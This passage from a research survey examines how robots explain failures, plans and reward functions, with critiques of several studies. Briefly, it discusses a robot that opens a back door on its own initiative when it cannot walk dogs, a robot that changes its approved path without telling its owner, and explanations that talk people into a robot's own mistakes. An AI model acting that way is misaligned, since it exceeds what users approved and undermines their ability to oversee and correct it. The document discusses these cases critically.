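The encoder reads the names of the objects in the area where the robot is working. The software represents each name as a word embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. After each name, the encoder updates a running summary:

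hᵢ = GRU(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the embedding of the current name and hᵢ₋₁ is the summary so far. The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a small network that learns how much of the old summary to keep.

The software then adds the name of the robot's target object and measurements including the robot's speed, its distance from the object, the object's distance from its neighbours, and whether the object is in the area. It also adds the status of each action (0 for under way, 1 for complete, −1 for failed). If the recognition step has a status of −1 and the milk is in the area, something is probably hiding the milk. If the milk is not in the area, it is missing.

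The decoder produces the explanation one word at a time. For each word, an attention mechanism gives more weight to the most relevant inputs. A second GRU combines the weighted inputs with the previous word and its own previous state, and the software picks the most probable next word. It stops when that word is an end marker.

Das and colleagues trained the model on simulations in the kitchen and tested it in a new office. On average, 81.81 per cent of its sentences matched the correct ones word for word. The office was only partly new, because each of its objects and locations had a counterpart in the kitchen, and the task and the six causes were the same. The model from the 2020 study had reached 89.7 per cent in the kitchen, where it sometimes confused "too far away" with "too close to other objects". The later model's mistakes in the office were further from the correct explanation,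 such as describing a motor fault as an object out of reach.

The simulation may also have made diagnosis easier than it would be in a real home. The robot's state included the location of every object, so the model's input could include the milk's location on the table even when the milk was out of the camera's view. A real robot would often be unable to determine whether the milk was hidden or missing.

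In a second experiment, 41 people diagnosed failures in the office, given either no explanation, a handwritten one or a generated one. Generated explanations clearly improved diagnosis (p = 0.00049). For remedies, the improvement over no explanation was not quite significant with generated explanations (p = 0.060) but was significant with handwritten ones (p = 0.038). Das and colleagues conclude that generated explanations work just as well as handwritten ones, because they found no significant difference between the two. With 12 to 15 people in a group, that is weak evidence of equality. They had also trained ten models and used the one that did best in the office, so a typical model would probably have helped less.

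### When the same failure comes back

People who live with a robot will see some failures many times and may tire of hearing the full explanation. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a robot can give shorter explanations over time. In the study, 55 people each worked with a real Baxter robot to fill a shelf, in four rounds of four objects. The researchers made the robot fail with nine of the 16 objects. It could not pick some of them up, others were too heavy for it to carry, and it could not reach the right part of the shelf with the rest.

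The robot always shook its head and made a gesture that matched the failure. It also spoke, at one of three levels of detail based on the explanations that Das and colleagues had tested. When it could not reach the shelf, at the low level it said "I can't place the object", then "Place it for me". At the medium level, it added that the destination was out of reach. At the high level, it also said that it could carry the object, and asked the person to put it on "the shelf location that is out of my reach".

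Three groups of 11 people heard the same level throughout. For a fourth group, the robot went from high to medium to low and used only gestures in the last round. For a fifth, it dropped from high to low after the first round. The results for the shelf failure, which occurred once each in rounds one, three and four, show the largest differences:

| Group | Detail in round 3 | People who put the failure right | Detail in round 4 | People who put the failure right |
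|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | Low | 2 of 11 | Low | 2 of 11 |
| Always medium | Medium | 5 of 11 | Medium | 4 of 11 |
| Always high | High | 8 of 11 | High | 8 of 11 |
| Slow reduction | Low | 2 of 11 | Gestures only | 5 of 11 |
| Fast reduction | Low | 4 of 11 | Low | 7 of 11 |

The amount of detail made no difference when the robot could not pick something up. In rounds three and four, everyone handed the object over, because the problem and the remedy were obvious. The shelf failure was harder to fix. In the first round, 20 of the 33 people who heard the high level of explanation fixed it, compared with two of the 11 who heard the low level. Khanna and colleagues suspect people understood that the robot couldn't place the object but didn't realise it belonged on the lower shelf, so they put it on the upper one.

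So an explanation of a failure should include whatever the helper needs to act and cannot work out from the scene. In this experiment, that was the location. The high level gave the location in both the request and the explanation, so the experiment cannot show that the history of earlier steps helped. More detail did not always help. In the first round, when an object was too heavy, six of the 11 people who heard the medium level dealt with it correctly, compared with nine of 11 at the low level.

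Practice did not make up for the missing information. In the group that always heard the low level, two of 11 people fixed the shelf failure in the first round, and two of 11 did in the last.

Khanna and colleagues found no significant difference in the later rounds between people who always heard the full explanation and people whose robot reduced the detail, so they conclude that both do about as well. The table gives reason to doubt this. In round three, eight of 11 people succeeded with the full explanation, compared with two and four in the groups that now heard less. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for eight against two, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The groups that heard less had heard the full explanation of the shelf failure only once, because that failure did not occur in round two. By round four, they had partly caught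 up.

A robot could instead wait until a person has dealt with a particular failure before explaining it in less detail. The researchers suggest using success in earlier rounds to decide how quickly to shorten the explanations. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a related method, in which one language model drafts an explanation from the robot's recent activity and a second adapts it to what the user already knows. If the software finds no record of the user knowing anything relevant, it gives the full explanation.

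People also rated their satisfaction with the explanations after each round, and Khanna and colleagues found no significant differences between levels of detail or between strategies. A manufacturer relying on these ratings might well choose the shortest explanation, even though it left nine of 11 people unable to fix the shelf failure.

### From a sensor record to an explanation

Das and colleagues' model can only choose among the causes in its training data. In *REFLECT*, Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) used GPT-4 for the diagnosis, a general-purpose language model that does not need a list of causes. They queried it in text, so their software first converts the robot's sensor record into words at three levels of detail.

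In one example, a robot has to boil water but drops the pot on the way to the stove. At the lowest level, the software uses camera images, depth measurements and the gripper's position to build a scene graph for each moment. The graph lists the relevant objects, their states (such as "filled with water") and the relations between them (such as "inside" or "on top of"). The software also matches sounds to a list of labels.

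The middle level keeps only the moments when the scene graph changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a step of its plan. The software turns each moment into a short caption. The caption from 36 seconds into the task records an empty gripper and the sound of something dropping. The top level keeps only the captions from the end of each step.

The software then prompts the language model, starting at the top level, to check whether the robot achieved the goal of each step. The output is "yes" until the robot tries to put the pot on the fourth burner, at 44 seconds. The software then supplies the middle-level captions up to that point and prompts the model for the cause. The model attributes the failure to the robot dropping the pot at 36 seconds. If every step succeeds but the task still fails, the software prompts the model to identify what was wrong with the plan. In one such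 case, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner but turned on the second.

Human evaluators judged whether the explanations for 100 simulated and 30 real failures were correct and informative:

| Setting | Faults in carrying out the plan | Faults in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 88.4% | 84.2% |
| Real robot arm | 68.8% | 78.6% |

In simulation, the software received the true identity and state of each object, but with the real arm it had to recognise them. The explanations for eight of the 30 failures with the real arm were inadequate. Without sound, the arm's success rate for faults in carrying out the plan fell from 68.8 to 50 per cent.

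Explanations also led to better remedies. In simulation, a language model planned the robot's recovery. When the model was given an explanation of the failure, the robot completed 79.1 per cent of the tasks after a fault in carrying out the plan, compared with 41.9 per cent without one. For faults in the plan itself, it completed 80.7 per cent with an explanation and 56.1 per cent without. Liu and colleagues did not test whether people also chose better remedies after reading the explanations. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that narrates what a robot is doing and that people can use when they help it recover.

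### How often the account is wrong

A wrong explanation can be worse than none. If the robot says the milk is too far away when the real problem is clutter, the helper may move the milk closer but leave it wedged between two bottles.

Later systems still explain some failures incorrectly. *RAIDER* (2025) describes a language-model agent that runs checks on the scene before it explains a problem, and 88.83 per cent of its explanations were correct. Almost half of the errors occurred because the agent skipped a necessary check. In about a quarter of the errors, the agent had the information it needed but drew the wrong conclusion, so better sensors alone would not have prevented them.

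A robot has to notice a failure before it can explain it. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge from images or video whether a robot had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of failures and successes that a model identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, scored 0.77. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success often depends on whether two parts are touching. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success.

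The benchmark includes 30 of the real failures from REFLECT, and Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 40 per cent of them. A robot that relied on it would have had nothing to explain in the other cases. Good results on one test may not carry over to another. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Guardian, specifically to detect robot failures and reported the best results to date on three real-world datasets, including REFLECT's. Navasardyan and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.63 for Guardian across their sources, and it recognised 30 per cent of the REFLECT failures. The two evaluations count different things, so the figures do not contradict each other, but they suggest caution about results that developers report for their own models.

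The value of an imperfect explanation depends on how well the helper would do without it. In the office simulations, the robot's explanations were right about 82 per cent of the time. A helper who cannot see the cause, knows only which action failed and has to guess between two remedies will be right half the time, so always believing explanations that accurate would be a clear improvement. But if the cause is in plain view and the helper would have found it nine times out of ten, always believing the robot makes them worse at the job. The explanation could reduce this risk by including evidence the helper can check, such as the sound of something falling.

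*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) warns against relying too heavily on imperfect models where safety is at stake. These experiments largely did not measure how people respond to false explanations. The robot in the shelf study never gave a false cause, and Das and colleagues did not report separate results for generated sentences that were wrong.

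A person who sees that a robot is mistaken may still have no way to correct it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) makes this point about explanations of a robot's beliefs. If the robot wrongly believes that the milk is in the fridge, an explanation can reveal the error, but the robot will keep looking there unless the person can change the belief. Few systems let a person start the recovery, according to the paper.

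### What a robot can learn from a repair

Suppose the coffee robot stops because the cup is out of reach, and its owner slides the cup closer. This is useful feedback about the fault, but an owner would do it whether or not they worry about the laptop. Since the action is equally probable under every set of weights, by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the robot's belief about what the owner values.

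Explanations of failures may also leave out mistakes about values. Das and colleagues assume that the robot's plan is sound and that something has stopped the robot from carrying it out. Nothing stops the coffee robot when it takes the cup past the laptop along path C. Every action ends with a status of 1, and a system like REFLECT would find that each step had succeeded and that the cup was in the right place. Neither system would produce an explanation, although this is the run the owner most needs to correct.

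A failure can reveal something about values if the robot chooses its own way around the problem. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) had 162 people read stories in which a robot could not do what its user had asked and did something else instead. When the robot named only the type of problem, 58 per cent of responses described the explanation as helpful. This rose to 83.3 per cent when it gave the reason for the problem, and to 93.2 per cent when it also justified its alternative. These percentages reflect opinions. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the explanations improved people's instructions, although some participants said they now knew how to phrase their next request.

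In one story, the user asks the robot to walk the dogs. The robot physically can't, so it opens the back door to let them out. Sixty-five per cent of readers considered this solution inappropriate, and some worried about burglars or the dogs getting lost. In a follow-up study with a physical robot and 24 participants, five said that a robot should not attempt its own repairs when safety was at risk.

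Objecting to the open door, unlike sliding a cup closer, is evidence of what the user values. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, the robot could infer from the objection that the user would rather the dogs miss their walk than have the door left open, and put more weight on security. But the user can object only after finding the door open. If the robot had described its plan first, the user could have stopped it while the dogs were still inside.

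## Telling people a plan before it is carried out

The dogs' owner needs to hear about the back door before the robot opens it, preferably near the start of the robot's description. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) studies which parts of a plan a robot should state first. They presented it at a conference in 2022 and posted it online in November 2025. In their scenario, an operator meets a robot in a warehouse corridor, doesn't know what it is doing, and asks for its plan. Robots usually list their steps in the order they will take them, so the operator would hear about corridors and doors before learning what the robot has come to fetch.

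### Which step to state first

The robot's software keeps two models. One holds the robot's actual goal and plan. The other is an estimate of what the listener expects, which spreads its probability over several possible goals and plans. Persiani and Hellström measure the gap between the two by cross-entropy, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities predicts another. When the robot has settled on one goal and one plan, this comes to

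gap = −log P(goal) − log P(plan | goal)

where P is the probability in the listener's model. (The full version counts the robot's beliefs about its surroundings together with the goal.) The gap is zero if the listener is already certain of both. With logarithms to base 2, the gap comes out in bits, and it grows by one bit each time the probability halves.

The software uses Bayes' rule to calculate how large the gap would be after the robot mentioned each possible set of steps, and picks the set that leaves the smallest gap. Mentioning a step that appears only in the robot's real plan reduces the gap most, while mentioning one that appears in every plan the listener thinks possible doesn't reduce it at all. Stating a step that isn't in the plan would make the gap infinite, so the method never picks a false statement.

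In an invented example, a robot's errand has five steps: go to the central corridor, enter the blue room, pick up a cube, return to the corridor and leave by the bottom door. The listener thinks four errands are equally likely, because the robot could pick up the cube or a circle from the same room and leave by the bottom or top door. The gap is therefore two bits. The table shows the probability the listener assigns to the right errand after each sentence.

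| Sentence | Increasing order (first step first) | Decreasing order (last step first) | Informative order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the corridor: 25% | Leave by the bottom door: 50% | Pick up the cube: 50% |
| 2 | Enter the blue room: 25% | Return to the corridor: 50% | Leave by the bottom door: 100% |
| 3 | Pick up the cube: 50% | Pick up the cube: 100% | Enter the blue room: 100% |
| 4 | Return to the corridor: 50% | Enter the blue room: 100% | Go to the corridor: 100% |
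| 5 | Leave by the bottom door: 100% | Go to the corridor: 100% | Return to the corridor: 100% |

The informative order needs two sentences, the decreasing order three and the increasing order all five. The listener can work out the remaining steps because the robot cannot pick up the cube without entering the room. The difference grows with longer plans. In one of Persiani and Hellström's own examples, the robot collects a blue cube and a red circle from separate rooms and leaves by the bottom door, in ten steps. A listener would know all three facts after three sentences in the informative order, seven in the decreasing order and ten in the increasing order.

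The researchers also ran the method on planning problems from six standard collections, without human listeners. It tended to choose steps that directly achieved part of the goal, which often came late in the plan. For the first tenth of the plan, usually one or two steps, telling the plan backwards closed the gap just as well. A robot with no model of its listener could therefore get some of the benefit by starting at the end.

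### How soon people guessed the goal

Ten people each worked through 12 scenarios in a study that used pictures of a warehouse and written sentences instead of a physical robot. The robot always had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors, and in half of the scenarios it also had to recharge. For each scenario, the software picked one of the three orders at random and revealed the plan one sentence at a time. After each sentence, participants chose one of three possible goals or said they didn't know.

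With the informative order, 85 per cent of guesses were right after people had heard a fifth of the plan, or about two sentences. To do as well, they needed to hear about half of the plan in decreasing order and almost all of it in increasing order. The first correct guess came significantly earlier with the informative order than with the increasing order (p = 0.0014). The advantage over the decreasing order is less certain (p = 0.04), because it would not be significant after a strict correction for two comparisons.

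Participants guessed goals and gave no corrections, so the study shows that the order of telling affects understanding but provides no evidence about feedback. It also tested only whether people understood the goal. Someone who hears about the cube and the door can name the goal without knowing the robot's route, which may be what they would object to. The owner of the coffee robot, for example, already knows where the cup is going but needs to hear that it will pass close to the laptop.

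The formula can handle this case in principle, through its second term. Suppose the robot estimates that its owner is certain of the goal but gives path C, the one past the laptop, a probability of only 10 per cent. The gap is then 3.3 bits, and a single sentence about the laptop closes it. But the robot's estimate has to be right. Persiani and Hellström assume that the listener knows the robot's own planning model, in which plans that score better are more probable. A coffee robot that scored each path with its own mistaken weights would conclude that its owner also expects path C, and so would see little reason to mention the laptop.

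### Changing what the person believes until the plan looks right

Other research assumes that the person and the robot may have different models of the task. In planning research, such a model lists the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot whose plan has the lowest total cost in its own model but not in the person's. The robot explains the plan by telling the person enough about its model that the plan has the lowest total cost in theirs too. To decide what to tell them, the software tries changes to the person's model one at a time, each taken from the robot's model, and looks for the smallest set that achieves this.

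One example uses a Fetch, the one-armed robot from the kitchen simulations. It must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down. The robot's plan also includes tucking in its arm, which looks to the person like a waste of time. The person's model of the robot lacks three facts that the robot's own model includes. Driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm also lowers the body. The robot has to state only the first, because once the person knows it, they can't think of a shorter plan that would work.

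An explanation this short may stop working later. If the person learns that driving also requires a lowered body, they will expect a separate step for that, and the plan will look wrong again. The robot can prevent this by stating the other two facts instead. The person then sees that tucking the arm also lowers the body, and the plan makes sense whatever else they learn.

The robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the person expects, which planning researchers call explicable behaviour. This can be inefficient or impossible. A Fetch that drove with its arm out to match an onlooker's expectations might fall over. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2018), by the same group, illustrates the trade-off. In a simulated search of a damaged building, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and required it to explain 2.5 changes to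 the person's map. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and required one change, while fully explicable plans had an average cost of 16 and required none. The averages come from partly different maps, which may account for some of the difference.

The 2018 study also tested the explanations on people. In the first part, 22 participants played the robot and annotated a teammate's outdated map to justify 12 routes. Most marked every difference between the maps, but when the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most marked only what the teammate needed in order to see that the route was the best. Some also compared the route's cost with that of the alternatives, which the researchers' method did not do.

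In the second part, 27 participants played the commander. They saw a route on a map that might be out of date and had to judge whether it was the best possible route or merely a workable one. They could request an explanation for a small penalty. Those who did mostly judged correctly, and most participants agreed that the explanations had helped. When the route was the best one on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, perhaps because the game penalized wrong answers more heavily than requests.

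### When the robot is the one in error

Model reconciliation moves the person's beliefs towards the robot's. If the robot is wrong, the procedure works just as smoothly and the person adopts the robot's mistake. In the 2018 study, the robot's map was always right and every route it proposed was workable, so a commander who believed everything the robot said would have done very well. The study therefore could not show how people handle a robot that is wrong.

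The problem is worse for values than for facts. A planning model includes costs, so a coffee robot could explain path C by telling its owner that it gives spill safety four times the weight of laptop distance. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines the person's model as their estimate of the robot's model. Path C is now the best path in that estimate, so the explanation counts as complete, even though the owner still wants path D and has just learned which weights they need to correct. The difference between understanding a plan and agreeing with it hardly matters with the Fetch, because anyone who learns that the robot must tuck its arm has no reason to disagree.

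Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that a person might respond to an explanation by negotiating a change to the robot's model, but they did not develop the idea. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* describes a system that allows such a change. It runs on a wheelchair with a robot arm. When the user asks why the arm cannot do something, a language model checks whether the robot knows the object, has located it, and meets the requirements of the action. The question indicates what the user believes, so the robot doesn't need a full model of the user in advance.

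If the robot explains that it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply, "But the drawer is actually closed!" The software then changes its record to "closed" and offers the action again. If an object is missing, the same language model searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the software accepts the user's claim and adds the object.

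The developers tested the system on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every case in which the robot had not located an object, and 78.8 per cent of cases in which the robot did not meet a requirement. Many of the errors came from odd labels. For example, the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its Ikea product name, and the language model sometimes took it for a bag. Adding a glossary of such names raised the second figure to 92.4 per cent. The system's suggestions for finding missing objects were right 78.1 per cent of the time.

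This answers the objection for facts about the scene, but the developers have not yet run a user study. The system also accepts the user's word about the drawer without checking it, so a mistaken user could introduce an error. Users cannot teach the robot new skills or objects in this way. The developers leave disagreements about goals to future work, so the system cannot yet act on an owner's objection that the laptop matters more.

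*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to handling disagreements about values. Its planning assistant lets a fire chief respond to a proposed plan with the steps they would have preferred. If the chief wants to send both small and big engines but the rules allow only one kind, the software explains the conflict and treats the request as evidence of what the chief wants. It can then build a workable plan that keeps as many of the requested steps as possible, ask the chief to choose between steps that clash, or offer the largest combinations that work. A chief who gives up the small engines to keep the big ones has stated a priority that the first plan did not reflect.

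The researchers tested the explanations but not this use of the answers. Of 35 students who saw a plan that looked unworkable to them, 32 asked for an explanation. Twenty asked why the system had chosen its plan, and 12 asked why it had not chosen theirs. Among students who received the two missing facts one at a time, 83 per cent accepted the plan, compared with 42 per cent of those who received both at once. The students had picked their own question, so the groups may have differed from the start. Acceptance is also a poor measure of good feedback, because a persuasive explanation of a bad plan would raise it too.

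Letting people argue with a robot's explanation can help them understand it without changing what the robot knows. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues had 97 people find out why a fictional home robot had lost its internet connection. Those who could question the robot's explanation scored 2.60 out of 4 on a comprehension test, compared with 0.30 for those who received a single explanation, perhaps partly because they received more information. The researchers also prove that every completed dialogue succeeds, but they count a dialogue as successful if the person can derive the robot's conclusion from the robot's arguments. The person can raise counterarguments and continue to disagree, but the robot doesn't update its knowledge in response.

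Surprise can also mean that the robot has the wrong instructions. *Goal Alignment* (2023) notes that people set goals according to what they believe about the robot. Someone who assumes that robots keep clear of electronics would not think to mention the laptop. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) counts a reward function as faulty if even one of the robot's best policies under it fails to meet the person's expectations. The robot should then look for a policy that meets them, or recognise that none exists. On this view, when an owner objects to path C, the robot should check whether its weights are wrong before it tries to change the owner's mind.

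### The same trip, explained before and after

Suppose the coffee robot is about to take path C on the second table. It could tell its owner, "I'm going to carry the cup close past the laptop because I can keep it steadier that way. Going round would keep it further from the laptop but make a spill more likely." Or it could give the same explanation after the trip. The reasons are the same, but what the owner can do with them depends on when the robot gives them.

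After the trip, the owner can compare the robot's account with what they saw, such as how close the cup came and whether any coffee spilled, so they would notice if the robot falsely claimed to have kept its distance. Before the trip, they can check only the present scene, such as whether there is room to go round, and have to trust that the robot will do as it says. They can't verify in either case that path D is riskier, because the robot hasn't taken it. But if they hear the claim beforehand, they can ask the robot to take D this time.

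An explanation given after the robot acts can also be shorter than one given beforehand. Chakraborti and colleagues observed in 2018 that a commander who sees the robot drive through a supposedly blocked corridor can conclude that the corridor is clear. If the robot were proposing the route, it would have to mention that the corridor is clear. But the commander cannot learn from watching the robot succeed why it preferred this route to another that would also have worked. The robot needs to explain the reasons for its choice whether it gives the explanation before or after acting, and it is these reasons that reveal its values.

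Feedback before the trip can still protect the laptop. The owner can reject the plan, as players could reject the scouts' proposals, or move the laptop out of the way. Moving the laptop suggests that the owner cares about it, but a robot that recorded only that the owner then let it take path C would learn the opposite. Feedback after the trip can improve only later trips, because it comes too late to prevent a coffee spill on this one.

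In principle, the robot learns as much about the owner's values whether the owner gives feedback before or after a plan is carried out. A preference for D over C is the same evidence either way. In the earlier example, that preference raised the robot's belief in the correct weights from 50 to 70 per cent, assuming that β, the reliability of the owner's choice, was 10. But people may judge a path less reliably from a description than after watching it. If β fell to 5 as a result, the robot's belief would rise to only 61 per cent. Showing the path on the table, or stating the distance to the laptop, could restore some of the lost reliability.

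Knowing the outcome can also distort the owner's feedback. They may approve of a choice they would have rejected in advance because the cup passed the laptop without incident, or blame a choice they would have accepted because someone bumped the table and the coffee spilled. A finished trip also doesn't always show what the robot intended, since the cup might have passed close to the laptop because the arm slipped. A plan stated in advance does show this, but it can still rest on an error, such as mistaking the laptop for a tray. The robot should therefore tell the owner what it has identified the object as, as well as how closely the cup will pass.

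When a robot explains its actions afterwards, the events are fixed and it may be unsure only of their causes, as when it explains a failure. When it explains a plan beforehand, it cannot be sure that the situation will stay the same. Persiani and Hellström's robot has one fixed plan, so it can say without qualification which door it will use, but a robot in a home may have to change its plan on the way. Suppose the owner approves path D and returns to their work, and then a child puts a toy in the way. If the robot switches to path C without telling the owner, they are worse off than if it had never explained its plan, because they have stopped watching.

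The robot could state the condition at the start: "I'll go round the laptop if the way is clear, and otherwise I'll stop and ask." If it has to change course without time to ask, it should report the change afterwards so the owner can compare what it did with what it said it would do. The owner's reaction then gives the robot feedback on a choice they had no chance to approve.

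## Which form of explanation best conveys what a robot values

The coffee robot could explain why it prefers path C by stating its weights or by showing what it would do on several tables. Sanneman and Shah sorted explanations into these two families in 2021 and described a planned experiment to compare them. The results appeared later in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), also by Sanneman and Shah, and in *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

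### Explaining by features and by behaviour

A feature-based explanation gives the weights, or at least their order. A behaviour-based explanation shows actions and leaves the person to infer the weights. Sanneman and Shah divide each type into three forms.

To compare the forms of explanation on one task, suppose the coffee robot uses all four features that Merker and colleagues defined, with weights of 0.4 for spill safety, 0.3 for distance from people, 0.2 for carrying height and 0.1 for laptop distance. Spill safety still has four times the weight of laptop distance, so if the paths on each table differ only in those two features, the robot takes path A on the first table and path C on the second, as before.

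| Family | Form | What the coffee robot would say or show |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Direct reward function | All four features with their weights |
| Features | Feature subset | "I care most about not spilling, then about keeping away from people." |
| Features | Abstraction | "Careful carrying counts for 0.6, and keeping clear of people and things for 0.4." |
| Behaviour | Demonstrated paths | Path C as its best path, then its worst, such as tipping the cup over the laptop |
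| Behaviour | Policy summary | Short clips of its choices in a few important situations |
| Behaviour | Reward decomposition | "Compared with path D, path C gains 0.08 on spill safety and loses 0.05 on laptop distance." |

The shorter forms can hide information the owner needs to give useful feedback. The subset leaves out the laptop because its weight is the lowest. The abstraction combines the laptop with distance from people, so the owner can't tell how little the laptop counts. A policy summary may skip the second table. The selection rule that Sanneman and Shah planned to use picks the situations where the best and worst actions differ most in expected return. By the robot's weights, the two paths differ by 0.07 on the first table and 0.03 on the second. A summary with room for one table would therefore show the first, where the owner and the robot agree.

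In each case the robot shortens the explanation according to its own weights, so it leaves out the feature it undervalues, which is the one the owner needs to correct. A robot could instead mention what the person seems to be missing. Sanneman and Shah cite a system by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes that infers a person's reward function from their actions and explains what is missing from it. A robot that is still learning its owner's values can't be sure where the gaps are, but it can mention the features it is least certain about. Merker and colleagues later compared naming such a feature with showing a run of the robot's policy.

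### Testing what the person has understood

The four tests that Sanneman and Shah proposed fall into the same two families. Two test knowledge of the features, by asking the person to describe how the robot decides or to pick features from a list. The other two test whether the person can predict behaviour, by asking them to choose between paths or to demonstrate the best one.

The feature tests compare the person's answers with the truth. For the ranking of the weights, the score is

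score = rankings in both lists / rankings in either list

An owner who wrongly ranks laptop distance above carrying height, but has everything else right, agrees with the robot on five of the six pairs. They rank the sixth pair in opposite orders, so the two lists share five of seven distinct rankings, and the score is 5/7, or 0.71. The same answer would score 0.67 by Kendall's tau, which Yuan and colleagues used for players' estimates of the scouts' weights.

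On the demonstration test, the 2021 formula gave 92 per cent to an owner who wrongly expected path D. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used a version that also takes account of the worst possible path:

score = 1 − (R(best) − R(person's)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

If C and D are the only paths on the table, D is the worst one, and the owner's score for choosing it drops from 92 per cent to zero. If the table also allowed a path that fell ten times as far short of C as D does, the owner would score 90 per cent for the same mistake. A high score on this test therefore means little if the task makes it easy to look competent.

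People can also pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose the owner believes that the weights are 0.32, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.18, in the right order. They would get full marks for ranking, but weights that close together would send the robot along path D. In *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (2023), Sanneman and Shah tested the four measures on people and ran a factor analysis, which looks for measurements that rise and fall together. They found two components, one for agreement about features and weights and one for agreement about behaviour. The 2021 plan also included adding all four scores into a total, which would hide this kind of difference.

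### What happened as the tasks got harder

Sanneman and Shah expected the best form of explanation to depend on the task, and they described four ways in which a task can be complex:

- Reward complexity is the number of features.
- Feature complexity is how hard each feature is for a person to interpret.
- Environment complexity covers such things as the number of possible situations and actions.
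- Situational complexity is how much else the person has to do while receiving the explanation.

They planned to use a small grid world, a game about landing a spacecraft, and a route-planning task with threats to avoid. In a fourth condition, people would do the route-planning task while watching over another robot. They predicted that explanations by features would work better in simple tasks and explanations by behaviour in complex ones. They also predicted that extra jobs would make people understand less, but would not change which kind of explanation worked better.

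The 2022 study varied the number of features in the reward function. With more features, people reported a higher workload and understood the reward function less well. Telling people the reward function directly was effective at every level of complexity. Abstractions helped people understand it better than any other form except telling them directly, and in the complex settings people also found abstractions less work and rated them more highly. Both forms explain the reward function in terms of its features, so the prediction that showing behaviour would work better in complex tasks did not hold, at least when the complexity came from the number of features.

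However, explanations that gave all or nearly all of the reward function were associated with more workload. Sanneman found the same trade-off between direct information and workload across the experiments in her thesis, which also varied the number of robots and the number of tasks people did at once. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the task and the person. People also gave better ratings to scenarios with more robots, and Sanneman suggests that several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few with complicated ones.

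The experiments probably make direct information look somewhat better than it is. A person who has just read the weights has already seen most of the answer to a test about weights, much as people in Das and colleagues' experiment had heard the answer to the diagnosis test. The tests of behaviour are fairer, because people have to work out what the weights imply. Sanneman also varied the number of features, tasks and robots, but not how easy the features were to interpret, and stated weights should do worst when features are hard to interpret.

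The experiments measured understanding and workload, but participants did not correct a robot afterwards. The idea that people teach better once they can see what the robot has learned is therefore still an assumption of this research. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) identifies a related gap in the research, which has focused more on how machines can learn from people than on how people can tell whether their feedback improved the machine's policy.

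### How much detail a person can use

If full information is tiring and abstractions lose some of it, a designer needs a way to choose the level of detail. Sanneman and colleagues borrowed one from information theory, the information bottleneck. It groups similar cases together so that the groups preserve as much information as possible about the reward, at a price for every bit of detail:

maximise (information about the reward) − λ × (information about the original cases)

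The method produces a few broad groups when the penalty λ is high and many narrow ones when it is low.

In the first experiment, people saw a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and 1, and had to find the most valuable route from a start to a goal. The explanation was a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions. The map's complexity is the number of bits it preserves about which square is which. One region preserves zero bits, two regions of similar size preserve about one, and eight preserve about three. The map's distortion is the average squared error of the best guess of each square's value, given only its region. If a region contains two squares worth 0.8 and 0.4, the best guess for both is 0.6, and the distortion is 0.04.

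More detail usually reduces distortion, so to separate the two, the researchers added maps that grouped the squares by column or row instead of by value. A map with five vertical strips is as complex as one with five well-chosen regions of the same size, but it shows much less about where the reward is.

Each person saw one grid where values fell steadily with distance from the best square and another where they were random. In a second experiment, people collected coloured samples whose value depended on how blue they were. Each experiment had 45 people after exclusions for incomplete or careless responses. The NASA Task Load Index, a standard set of six questions about how demanding a task was, measured workload. The table shows Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently two quantities rise or fall together.

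| Task | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and demonstration score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, steady values | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, steady values | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, values in steps | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

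People understood the rewards less well when the maps distorted them more. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, but became significant in both experiments when the researchers combined each person's two scenarios and allowed for some people reporting more workload than others.

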